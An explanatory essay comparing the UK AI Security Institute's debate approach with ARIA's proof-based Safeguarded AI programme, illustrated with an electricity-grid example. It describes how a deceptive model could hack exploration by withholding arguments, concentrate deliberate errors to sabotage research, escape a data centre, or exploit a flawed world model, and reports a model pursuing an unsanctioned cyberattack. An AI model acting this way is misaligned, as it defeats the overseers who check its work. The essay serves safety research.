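# How safety organisations divide research between AI debate and guaranteed-safe AI

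## The problem both approaches address, and who funds them

AI debate and guaranteed-safe AI are both meant to help people use AI systems whose work they cannot check themselves and whose good behaviour they cannot take for granted. Debate is a training and oversight method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides which one wins. Under guaranteed-safe AI, people accept an AI's output only if it comes with a checkable proof, relative to a mathematical model of the world, that the output meets a safety specification. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built its work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) around debate. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on requiring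 such proofs.

Suppose the operator of an electricity grid asks an AI system to write the control software that sets, second by second, how much power each generator and battery supplies. The operator also asks it for a report recommending how to run the grid over the coming winter. The system knows more about power engineering than the engineers who must approve its work.

Grid operators have reason to want to use AI. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, a figure ARIA used to justify its programme in its launch statement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). Millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries are due to join the grid over the next decade, too many for one control room to direct individually. *ARIA SAGEflex*, a grid project linked to the programme, argues that groups of AI agents that learn by trial and error could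 coordinate these devices. It adds that grid operators will not adopt such agents because the agents lack safety guarantees.

### Why human ratings stop working

Developers shape much of an AI system's behaviour through human feedback. People score or compare the system's outputs, and training makes outputs like the ones they rated highly more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad.

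If the grid's engineers rate a hundred versions of the control software, they can see whether the code is tidy and whether it copes with the breakdowns they thought to simulate, but not a flaw that appears only when two particular lines fail within the same minute. Versions with and without the flaw get the same score, so training does nothing to remove it. If the flawed version costs less to run or comes with a more persuasive explanation, training will favour it. Once the engineers cannot detect a flaw, their ratings reward work that looks right to them. Asking the system to justify itself does not obviously help. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may be no better at judging a very capable system's justification than at judging the behaviour itself.

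Jacob Pfau, a researcher on AISI's alignment team, described existing methods as inadequate "even ignoring deceptive alignment", that is, even if no system ever feigns good behaviour to pass its training. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, he attributes this to the lack of a good training objective for tasks that no human has already labelled with the right answer. A system with aims of its own would make matters worse, since it could put its errors where the raters are least likely to look. Buhl and colleagues take no position on how likely that is, but they treat it as a real possibility and ask how a developer could argue convincingly that a particular system is free of it.

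The volume of AI-written software causes a second shortage, of reviewers' time. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that has guided ARIA's programme since May 2026, that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Her example is a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken a human engineer between two and seventeen weeks. Even a reviewer who could follow every line of the grid software might not have time to read it.

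Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot judge unaided. AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes the task as correctly rewarding the right behaviour when humans cannot efficiently judge it. Most of these methods, including debate, use AI systems to help people supervise AI systems.

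In a debate, a second AI system helps the human judge by arguing against the first. For example, one system proposes that the grid can safely hold less power in reserve this winter. The other, which is equally capable, is rewarded for finding flaws in the proposal, and a judge who could not have found them alone decides whether the objection stands. Researchers hope that recognising a flaw is much easier than discovering it. If so, a system in training learns that a false claim will probably be exposed and lose it the round, so honesty becomes the winning strategy. The aim is an AI that people can mostly believe. AISI's alignment team chose honesty as its first target partly because so many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and partly because an honest system is useful for everything else. The grid's operator, for instance, could ask it whether a planned change would be dangerous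 and act on the answer.

Guaranteed-safe AI does not require engineers to trust the AI system. For a power grid, the operator's engineers would first specify what the control software must never do, such as let the yearly probability of a blackout rise above a tiny figure, and supply a mathematical model of the grid. The AI must then deliver the software with a proof that it stays within the limit. A small, well-understood program checks the proof and rejects it if it is invalid, however the AI produced it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) set out the original plan, in which people would work with frontier AI to build a "gatekeeper", a verified system that a powerful AI's actions would have to pass through. The approach relies on proofs that can be very hard to find but easy to check, so engineers can leave the search to an AI they do not trust.

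### Evidence about a system, proof about its output

ARIA's approach builds on formal verification, in which an engineer states a requirement in a mathematical language and then proves that a program or design satisfies it in every situation the mathematics covers. A computer checks each step of the proof. Testing the grid software in ten thousand simulated storms shows only how it behaves in those storms, whereas a proof covers every storm the model can represent, including ones nobody thought to simulate. Ammann cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, as a precedent. In a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. The labour needed for a proof has grown disproportionately with the size of the system, but ARIA expects AI to reduce it.

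With debate, researchers train a system, observe how it does, and infer that its next answer will probably be honest too. That inference can fail if the AI meets circumstances unlike those in its training, because it is about the AI itself, whereas a proof is about what the AI made. If the control software provably keeps the grid stable, it does so even if its author was hostile. But the proof depends on the model of the grid and the requirement it was given. If the engineers' model leaves out the gas network that feeds half the power stations, the grid could still fail despite a flawless proof.

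AISI relies on both proof and experiment. In May 2025 its alignment team said that experiments on current models may be too weak a basis for safety, while full formal verification "may be too hard to realistically achieve". The team instead proposes an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method reaches a tolerably low rate of unsafe behaviour if given enough training and data, under stated assumptions. Because this proof is about the training process, researchers must still show, largely by experiment, that a real training run has reached the point where the proof applies. Under ARIA's approach the proof is about the finished software, so nobody needs to know how training went.

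The two jobs on the grid are not equally suited to these methods. Control software is well suited to proof because it is already formal, and "keep the frequency within these limits" is a requirement one can write down. It is poorly suited to debate training as Buhl and colleagues conceive it. Their argument allows for a small proportion of bad outputs, so it applies only where a few mistakes do little damage, whereas a single mistake by a grid controller can do a great deal.

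The position is roughly reversed for the winter report. It combines forecasts, engineering judgement and guesses about how much risk the public will bear, and it is hard to see what a proof of the whole report would establish. An opponent who attacks its weakest paragraph could be useful. This division between the approaches is only approximate, however. Ammann wants verified planning tools whose recommendations carry guarantees relative to a formal model, which would make it possible to prove parts of the report. Buhl and colleagues restrict their sketch to questions about AI research and exclude those that depend on value judgements, so debate as they describe it would not settle how much risk the public should bear.

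Whichever method the operator used, it would have to persuade someone, perhaps a regulator, that the result was fit to switch on. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. AISI takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which also requires the argument to be compelling and comprehensible. For the grid, the top claim might be that the AI's software will not cause a regional blackout when run on this network with these backup controls. Narrower claims would support it, backed by a proof that the software meets its specification, measurements showing that the model matches the real grid, a report from a well-paid team that tried and failed to break the system, and an account of who can switch it off. A formal proof and a record of debate training can therefore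 each be part of a safety case, but neither is a safety case on its own.

Nobody can yet write a full safety case for an AI system much more capable than its overseers. AISI acknowledged this in 2024, when it began its work on safety cases, and a year later Buhl and colleagues judged that their sketch of one could not yet support a strong argument that a system is aligned. They published it so that other researchers could see from its marked gaps which problems need solving.

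### What the two bodies are for

AISI was founded in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Its purpose, according to its *Our Research Agenda*, is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its own scientists test new models before and after release for their usefulness to hackers and other criminals, study dangerous uses of AI in science, and investigate whether autonomous systems could escape human control. Other teams, including the alignment team, work on remedies, so debate is a small part of the institute's work even though it is central to its alignment research.

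AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on the goodwill of the leading developers (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). But it moved closer to the centre of government in July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). By October it was evaluating the latest generation of models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The same announcement included plans to better protect utilities and hospitals against AI systems that evade human oversight, which brings the grid example fairly close to current policy.

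Parliament provided for ARIA in a 2022 Act, and the agency was established in January 2023 with a remit similar to DARPA's. It pays outside researchers to attempt things that may well fail. An ARIA programme is supposed to change people's sense of what is possible, have the potential for very large social and economic returns, and be unlikely to happen without the agency. Safeguarded AI, which ARIA unveiled in April 2024 (The Next Web, 2024), fitted that description. ARIA observed that very little research money had gone into quantitative approaches to AI safety, and it wanted to aim for the standard of assurance found in nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

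These remits probably explain part of the difference in method. A body that examines the models companies build will look for ways to train and assess such models, while an agency told to fund what others will not is freer to ask for something no leading developer currently does.

Still, the two bodies differ only in emphasis. Taxpayers fund both, and each has shown interest in the other's methods. In its 2024 plan for safety-case research, AISI said it would add collaborations "around guaranteed safe AI", but left open whether formal proofs could scale to frontier models. It later listed both debate and worst-case guarantees about behaviour among the alignment methods it wanted improved. These are statements of intent, and the team's published agenda of May 2025 is mostly about debate.

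On ARIA's side, Ammann lists scalable oversight among the capabilities the programme wants to develop, though she uses the term a little differently. She means tools that let a few people keep a real understanding of a research project that AI agents are advancing much faster than those people are used to, and she does not mention how to reward a system in training. Her list of unsolved questions shows the common ground more clearly. ARIA's approach does not require anyone to trust the AI blindly, but she writes that how much the AI can help engineers build models and proofs still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. The programme therefore monitors whether alignment methods keep working as models improve.

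## The UK AI Security Institute's case for debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when they worked at OpenAI and before the institute existed. Geoffrey Irving later took the idea into government as AISI's research director and then its chief scientist. A debate runs to several turns because the system that points out a flaw may be mistaken, and the person judging may be unable to tell. The first system therefore needs a chance to reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches a point that the person can judge.

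### How a debate runs

For the electricity grid's winter report, the question is whether the grid can safely hold 500 megawatts less power in reserve. Two AI systems, usually copies of one model, read the question, and each commits to an answer. Irving and colleagues chose not to assign sides, to avoid training a system to fool people, so both systems may give the same answer. In this example, one system, the proposer, answers yes and the other, the critic, answers no.

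The proposer breaks its case into narrower claims: that demand will peak below a certain level, that enough gas plants will be running, and that the undersea cables from the Continent will be working in January. The critic attacks only the claim it rates weakest, the one about the cables. The proposer defends that claim by splitting it into one about each cable. After a few more rounds, the two systems disagree about a single fact, whether the repair notice for one cable gives its return date as 10 January or 10 February. The judge reads the notice and decides who was right, which settles the whole debate and determines the reward for training. The winner gains what the loser loses, and the developer adjusts the model to make winning moves more likely.

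The proposer loses if the critic refutes a single claim, even if the rest of the case stands. This rule suits the argument about the reserve, which fails if any of its parts fails, but it works less well for a conclusion built on many weak pieces of evidence. For those conclusions, Irving and colleagues would have the debaters attach a level of confidence to each point, so that the critic could win only by showing that a point was overconfident. They would also let a debater say that a question is too hard to settle in the time available, provided it can defend this against its opponent.

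Training would involve more debates than people could judge, so people would judge only some of them, and developers would train another model to predict human verdicts. After training, developers could use the system's opening answer without holding a debate. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They saw this claim as something to test by experiment, and it could hold for some subjects but not others.

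### How one checked claim can stand for a million

Debate saves the judge work because it follows a single line of argument. If every claim rests on two narrower ones, an argument with 20 levels has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, claims at the bottom, which is more than anyone could check. But if the critic picks one of the two claims at each level, the judge has only one left to check after 20 choices.

Irving and colleagues show why this can work with a puzzle about prime numbers. Suppose the proposer says that there are 82,026 primes below 1,048,576, when there are 82,025. It must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and these must add up to its total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too. If the proposer gives the correct 43,390 for the lower half, it has to give 38,636 for the upper half, which is one too many. The critic points to the upper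 half, the proposer splits that in two, and the process repeats. After 20 splits a single number remains, and the proposer has made a false statement about whether it is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and tested one number. If the proposer had given the right total, it could have answered truthfully at every step, and the critic would have had no false figure to point to.

Each extra level doubles the number of claims at the bottom but adds only one exchange to the debate. With 40 levels, the judge would still check just one of more than a trillion claims.

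The general result concerns complexity classes, which group problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, H can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI system gives it evidence x to check, H can settle the problems in NP, where a "yes" is easy to confirm even if it is hard to find. If a critic can then make any reply y, the first system wins only if it has some x that survives every reply. In symbols, where q is the question, this condition is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

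Every further turn adds another "there is an x" or "for every y" to the formula. If the number of turns can also grow as a fixed power of the question's length, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and, computer scientists believe, much harder problems, such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. A weak judge could therefore, in principle, supervise systems that solve problems much too hard for the judge to solve alone.

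Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", because they did not expect any practical AI system to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem also assumes optimal play, so the critic always knows which half is false. A critic can work that out for a count of primes, but may not be able to in an argument about engineering. A long false argument whose flaw neither side can find (an obfuscated argument) would then win. The judge must also be reliable, because the verdict depends on one claim. If the judge is wrong about even one claim in the million, a dishonest critic can steer the debate towards it.

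Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. Two of the six authors worked at AISI. In their version, the proposer carries out a computation, laid out as a circuit of simple logic gates, and writes down the output of every gate. The critic then names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate and three for its output and two inputs, or 23 bits in total. A circuit of a billion gates would need only about 33.

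The paper presents this as a sign that people could oversee complex tasks with very few judgements. The result is encouraging for the judge's time, but the proposer still has to write out the whole computation, and the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A bit is also much easier to judge than a sentence. Anyone can check a logic gate against a table, but the judge in the cable dispute has to know what counts as a return to service.

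### A safety case for an AI researcher

In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues published a sketch of what else a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate. They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own research. One copy advises the staff and cannot run code. Another works as a research agent in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send the agent a question that would take a person one to three working weeks to answer. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, and the staff then reset the data centre.

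The agent might sabotage the research by faking data, rigging an experiment or reporting false conclusions. If the research was about making the company's next model safe, the damage might not surface until that model was in use. Buhl and colleagues therefore want to show that the agent is honest, meaning that it gives correct answers. This is stricter than the everyday sense, since an honest person can be mistaken.

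The paper's abstract sets out the argument in four claims: the agent "has become good at the debate game"; good performance in the game implies that the agent is "mostly honest"; the agent will not become "significantly less honest" during deployment; and the deployment context is "tolerant of some errors".

**The agent is good at the game.** In the body of the paper, the claim is that training has reached "an approximate global equilibrium". At an equilibrium, neither debater could expect to win more by changing how it plays. Developers can see when the debaters' scores stop improving, but that shows only that small changes no longer help, and a very different way of playing might still do better.

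A model could also hold back on purpose. Suppose a debater could make an excellent counterargument but never does, to keep people from learning of it. Training then never rewards the argument, and the scores level off just as they would if the debater were doing its best. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The developer needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried.

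Buhl and colleagues do not know how to establish that the proposer is playing close to its best. One early idea is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic against it. If the critic finds no better replies, the proposer was probably playing close to its best. But a critic that was also holding back would find no better replies either. They expect to need new techniques that look inside the model, and they admit that their reason for regarding exploration hacking as the main obstacle is "mostly a hunch". They prefer this problem to detecting a scheming model because whether a model is missing out on reward is a more precise question than whether it has bad intentions.

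**Being good at the debate game means being honest.** Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge each path. They need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the first half of this, and the team hopes that a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, will deal with them. It works only when an argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not change its conclusion. Many arguments are less stable than they look. If a conclusion needs 20 independent claims to be true and each has a 99% chance, the conclusion has an 82% chance. If each claim has a 97% chance instead, the figure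 falls to 54%. The new protocol gives no answer to an unstable question, which is safe but makes the protocol useless if it happens often.

The imaginary procedure could also be wrong. Good researchers often know which experiment to try without being able to defend the choice step by step, and debate may undervalue that kind of knowledge. A debater could use a word in different senses in different branches of its argument, and a judge who sees only one branch would never notice. Judges' random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but if people consistently fall for the same bad argument, training will teach the model to use it. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

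A model could behave honestly during training but change once people started to rely on it, either because it met unfamiliar problems or because it had been pretending. The proposed remedy is to keep training the model while it is in use. Every answer and action still goes to debate, and the developers regularly update the model with the same rewards as before. Dishonesty therefore continues to be punished, as long as debate can detect it.

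As a further check, a version of the model trained for the purpose debates the finished paper several times, and the staff use the paper only if it passes every time. If the debates were independent, a misleading paper with a 10% chance of passing one would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five. But they are not independent, because the same checker is used each time, and if a blind spot makes it miss a flaw once, it will probably miss that flaw again.

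This continuous checking takes more work than the original design. In 2018 Irving and colleagues expected developers to stop holding debates once training was over, but under Buhl and colleagues' proposal developers have to continue them for as long as anyone uses the system.

**The setting tolerates errors.** Debate training can at best make mistakes rare. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% that takes a million decisions will make about 1,000 errors. If each costs the company £100 in wasted computing, the total is £100,000, which it can afford. But if a single error lets the agent copy itself out of the data centre, a low average error rate isn't enough. Even at a rate of one in a million, the company should expect one error over the same number of decisions.

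Buhl and colleagues bound the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, at order ρk√T + ρε′T, where ρ is the most damage one decision can do, k is the delay before retraining, T is the number of decisions and ε′ is the error rate that training leaves behind. The first term grows more and more slowly as the system learns from new situations. The second term, which is the £100,000 in the example, grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Both terms are tolerable only if ρ is small, which is what researchers mean by a low-stakes setting.

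The offline data centre is meant to keep ρ small. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and argue that a small number of errors would still not be enough to sabotage a project. Suppose that a run consists of 2,000 actions, and that at least 20 of them must be bad to get a false result past all the checks. At an error rate of 0.1%, the agent makes an average of two errors per run. If errors occur independently, the chance of 20 or more in the same run is less than one in a trillion.

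But a hostile agent would not err at random. A million decisions make 500 such runs, with about 1,000 errors in total. The agent could save 20 errors for the run that mattered and behave perfectly in ten others without raising its average error rate. In its May 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team describes the worst case as a model that can "strategically control the failures". The resets make planning across runs harder, but Buhl and colleagues accept that separate runs of one model might coordinate without communicating, because they would reason in the same way.

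Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the sketch to more dangerous systems by debating many candidate actions before the system takes any of them, and by searching for situations in which a model would misbehave. They are "far from confident" that either will work. More immediately, they hope that a fairly early system, kept in careful conditions, could do some of the research needed to make later ones safe.

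### Why the alignment team chose debate

The argument's many gaps were much of its appeal to the team as a basis for a research programme. According to UK AISI's agenda, alignment researchers tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test, and can neglect others that a whole method depends on. By writing out a safety case, the team could identify these neglected problems, restate each one in the language of an established field, and pay specialists in that field to work on it, including people who had never worked on AI safety.

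For example, the team turned human error into a problem that a theorist can solve by supposing that the judge gives wrong answers to some small, unknown share of questions. The task is to design a debate that detects when those errors could reverse the result, and then reports uncertainty instead of a verdict. Exploration hacking led to a different problem, finding the inputs that would make an apparently well-behaved model act badly. Specialists in the inner workings of neural networks can attempt this without knowing anything about debate, while debate theorists continue their own work, assuming that someone will solve it. The team thought that existing problems could keep ten times as many theorists busy.

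Much of this research would still be useful if debate failed. Pfau said in his 2025 talk that the same questions would need answers if another scalable oversight method replaced debate. One reader of the agenda, who did not expect debate to succeed, welcomed the agenda for that reason. This makes the research less risky, but it is a better argument for writing safety cases than for choosing debate.

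Debate also fits the way companies already build language models. Buhl and colleagues start with a model that has learned to predict text, then train it further with rewards from debates. Developers already use the same two stages, and debate changes only where the rewards come from. It doesn't restrict the model's internal design. Irving and colleagues considered this important in 2018 because a safe method that produced much weaker systems would struggle to compete with unsafe ones. Current practice may now be even closer to debate. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, Irving said he believed that AI companies already train models against the models' own critiques on tasks with no clear right answer.

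The similarity applies only to the training, not to the assurances around it. No developer can yet supply an exploration guarantee, and constant debate during deployment would make every decision more expensive. Irving said in the same interview that alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and that companies in a race would struggle to adopt them without some government pressure.

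Some safety engineers think the institute's safety cases follow too little of the method they are named after. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for AI, including AISI's, concentrate on the moment of release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made sound decisions throughout its design, not because test flights ended without a crash. In safety engineering, a safety case begins with a system's development and continues until the system goes out of service.

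The debate sketch answers part of this criticism, since its main evidence concerns how developers train the model and it extends through deployment. It covers less of the broader process that Feakins and colleagues describe, in which engineers identify every hazard and decide how much risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues name three ways the agent could cause harm (sabotaged papers, malicious code and escape from the data centre) but work through only the first.

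### What the institute rejects in formal verification

The alignment team's doubts about formal verification concern a specific kind of proof, one about the model itself. Pfau described full verification as a proof that a model will produce only safe code, with no hidden backdoors, whatever input it receives. He called this the best thing one could hope for but said it "seems hard". The proof would have to cover a neural network whose billions of parameters were set by training, not designed piece by piece by an engineer. AISI's official agenda also refers to proof that "an AI system obeys some specification".

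ARIA's programme does not require that, because its proofs concern what the model produces. Control software is much smaller than the model, and the model can write it in a form that is easier to prove correct. The team's pessimism is therefore no reason to expect ARIA to fail, but it explains why AISI sought another kind of assurance for answers like the winter report, which have no formal standard of correctness.

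The team's alternative, the asymptotic guarantee, is also weaker than it sounds. Resolution, a non-profit that Irving and others from the team launched in June 2026, says that such guarantees exist for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and that it does not intend to prove any for them. It aims to prove theorems about training processes that satisfy certain assumptions, then make real training fit those assumptions as closely as it can. The founders concede that debate would be "useless" if its equilibria were safe but practical training could not reach them.

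The theorems are not ready either. Irving told 80,000 Hours that one can write down a simple mathematical model of a superintelligent system and ask whether any known form of scalable oversight would reliably work on it. Nobody could yet prove that one would. A developer who relied on debate in 2026 would therefore have lacked both the theorem and a way to show that it applied.

### Debate at the institute in late 2026

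AISI may no longer do much research on debate itself. In 2025, the alignment team called scalable oversight its initial focus and published six posts on debate. Hilton (2025) collected them as the "Debate Sequence" in *UK AISI Alignment Team*. The paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues followed in February 2026. Four months later, Irving, Pfau and other members of the team left for Resolution.

By mid-November 2026, the institute's blog, *Updates on AISI's work*, listed no post from that year with "debate" in its title. Its alignment posts that year were mostly about how existing models behave. In April the institute reported on tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, the danger Buhl and colleagues had hoped to rule out through training. In October it examined why the model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned cyberattack. When asked on the podcast what the institute should do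 in the years before superintelligence, Irving spoke about safeguards, policy advice and testing for dangerous capabilities, and did not mention debate.

UK AISI still funds outside research through grants from its Alignment Project, which by the institute's own account drew many of its questions from scalable oversight and debate. In August 2026, the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, still listed help from an alignment team among the support for grant-holders. UK AISI also said there that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to fund other academic work. The institute does not appear to have announced an end to its own debate research, but the people who led it now work at Resolution, where debate is one of several lines of research.

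## ARIA's original case for guaranteed-safe AI

David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", conceived Safeguarded AI and led the programme at its launch. The Next Web described him as a co-inventor of the cryptocurrency Filecoin and said he had done extensive research on AI safety. In May 2024 he and 16 co-authors published the general theory behind the programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). They argue that developers of dangerous systems should have to supply a number, such as an upper limit on the yearly probability of a disaster, and a way for others to check it. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Nora Ammann, whose own thesis replaced Dalrymple's at ARIA two years later. At the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety, Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark had discovered how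 similar their plans were, and they thank AISI for hosting the summit.

### World model, specification, verifier

A guarantee of this kind has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification in the world model and produces a result that outsiders can inspect.

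Dalrymple and colleagues set a condition for each part. The specification should encode the risks that society is willing to run, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier's result must be quantitative. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where effects are uncertain, it must err on the side of including too many possibilities.

Their formal definition shows exactly what the guarantee covers. For the electricity grid, let π be the controller, a rule that chooses an action on the basis of everything it has observed so far. Let m be the world model. Given the state of the grid and an action, m returns a set of probability distributions that the next state might follow. The specification ψ assigns each pair of controller and model a number between 0 and 1, here the probability that the grid's frequency leaves its safe band. The verifier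 calculates or bounds that number, and the operator may use the controller if, for instance,

ψ(π, m) ≤ ε.

The guarantee is that a given controller, in a given model of the grid, will break a given specification with a probability of at most ε. The real grid does not appear in this expression. Without a world model, engineers could prove statements only about the controller's inputs and outputs, such as that it never sends a battery an impossible command, and could not prove anything about blackouts.

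Each part can be stronger or weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative result |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions and preferences | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Rules in ordinary language, read by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
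| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Test templates with randomised contents |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Formal logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
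| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same search, starting where failure looks likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

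They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. At level 7, if a search has found nothing after a month, nobody can tell whether it has covered nearly all the possibilities or hardly any.

The other two parts need not be at the top of their scales. For the grid, power engineers could audit a causal model (level 3) and write a rule about frequency by hand (also level 3). Nobody would have to encode everything people value. In an earlier plan, *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple proposed specifying only the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. The 2024 paper adds that it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely. An AI told to keep blackouts below a limit has no reason to go further once it has done so, unlike one told to make the grid as stable as possible.

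One system can also combine levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. An accurate and easy-to-read model of human behaviour would amount to a general AI, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest not trying to predict people precisely. The grid model could instead list the ways households might respond to a price change, and the verifier would have to show that the specification holds for all of them.

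### A certificate for the grid

Britain's grid runs at about 50 hertz, and its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Suppose a power station fails and the frequency drops to 49.8 hertz. An AI has written a controller that uses batteries to restore the frequency. The specification requires the probability of reaching 49.5 hertz before recovering to 50 to be at most ε, which the operator sets at 0.2%.

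The world model in this example is much simpler than a real one. The frequency moves in steps of 0.1 hertz. Under the AI's controller, it has a 90% chance of rising one step each second and a 10% chance of falling one step. The event ends when the frequency reaches either 50 or 49.5 hertz.

To prove that the controller meets the specification, the AI supplies a function V that gives every state of the grid a danger score. The score must meet three conditions:

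- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state s.
- V(s) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
- E[V(next state) | current state s] ≤ V(s) in every safe state where the event is still running. In words, the score never rises on average.

If V meets all three, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most V(s₀), the score at the start. To see why, imagine a great many runs of the event, and freeze the score of each run when it ends. Since the score never rises on average, its average over all the runs after n seconds is still at most V(s₀). Every run that has failed by then contributes at least 1 to that average, and every other run contributes at least 0. The average therefore cannot be lower than the proportion of runs that have failed:

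P(unsafe within n seconds) ≤ E[V after n seconds] ≤ V(s₀).

This is true for every n, so it is true however long the event lasts. The result, known as Ville's inequality, also means that a gambler who starts with £1, never borrows and plays only games that are fair or worse has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching £1,000.

For the example, let k be the number of steps below 50 hertz, so that the event starts at k = 2 and fails at k = 5. The AI offers V(k) = 9^(k−5). This gives scores of 1/729 at 49.8 hertz, 1/81 at 49.7, 1/9 at 49.6 and 1 at 49.5. All of them are positive, and the unsafe state scores 1. At 49.7 hertz, the expected score a second later is

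10% × 1/9 + 90% × 1/729 = 1/81,

which is the same as the current score, so it does not rise. The same calculation works in the other safe states. The starting score of 1/729 is about 0.137%, which is below 0.2%, so the controller meets the specification. In a model this small one can also work out the exact probability of failure, which is 0.135%.

The probability limit applies to a single power station failure. If power stations failed in this way 100 times a year, the limit for the whole year would be about 14%, and over an unlimited future the grid would almost certainly leave its band. A useful specification therefore needs to cover a fixed period. The same method works if the AI treats the time remaining in that period as part of the state.

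### Untrusted search, trusted check

The check did not depend on how the AI came up with 9^(k−5). On a real grid, the state would include thousands of voltages, power flows and battery levels, and V might be a neural network that took ingenuity and a lot of computing power to find, but the three conditions would be the same. Because there are infinitely many states, the checker could not try them one by one, so the AI would also have to prove that the conditions hold everywhere. It might do this by dividing the states into a finite number of regions and bounding the score in each.

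Engineers call functions like V barrier certificates. In his programme thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple hoped to combine them with other kinds of proof in one language, to give an AI as many ways as possible to make a valid argument. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof, so people need to understand only that program, not the AI or the proof.

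Suppose the AI is trying to cause a blackout and gives every safe state a score of zero, which would falsely imply that there is no risk. The check fails at 49.6 hertz, where a 10% chance of moving to a state that scores 1 makes the expected score 0.1 rather than zero. A correct checker will reject any false certificate, but the AI could still decline to find a certificate, and the operator would then have to do without the controller.

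A mistake in the world model is much harder to catch. Suppose that many solar farms disconnect when the frequency falls, and the engineers did not know this. The real chance of a further fall each second is 30%, rather than the 10% in their model. At 49.7 hertz the expected score is then nearly three times the current one, so V does not meet the third condition on the real grid and Ville's inequality does not apply. The true probability of reaching 49.5 hertz is 6.5%, almost 50 times the certified limit. The checker would still accept the certificate, because the proof contains no error. A hostile AI that knew about the solar farms could choose a controller that was safe only in the engineers' model.

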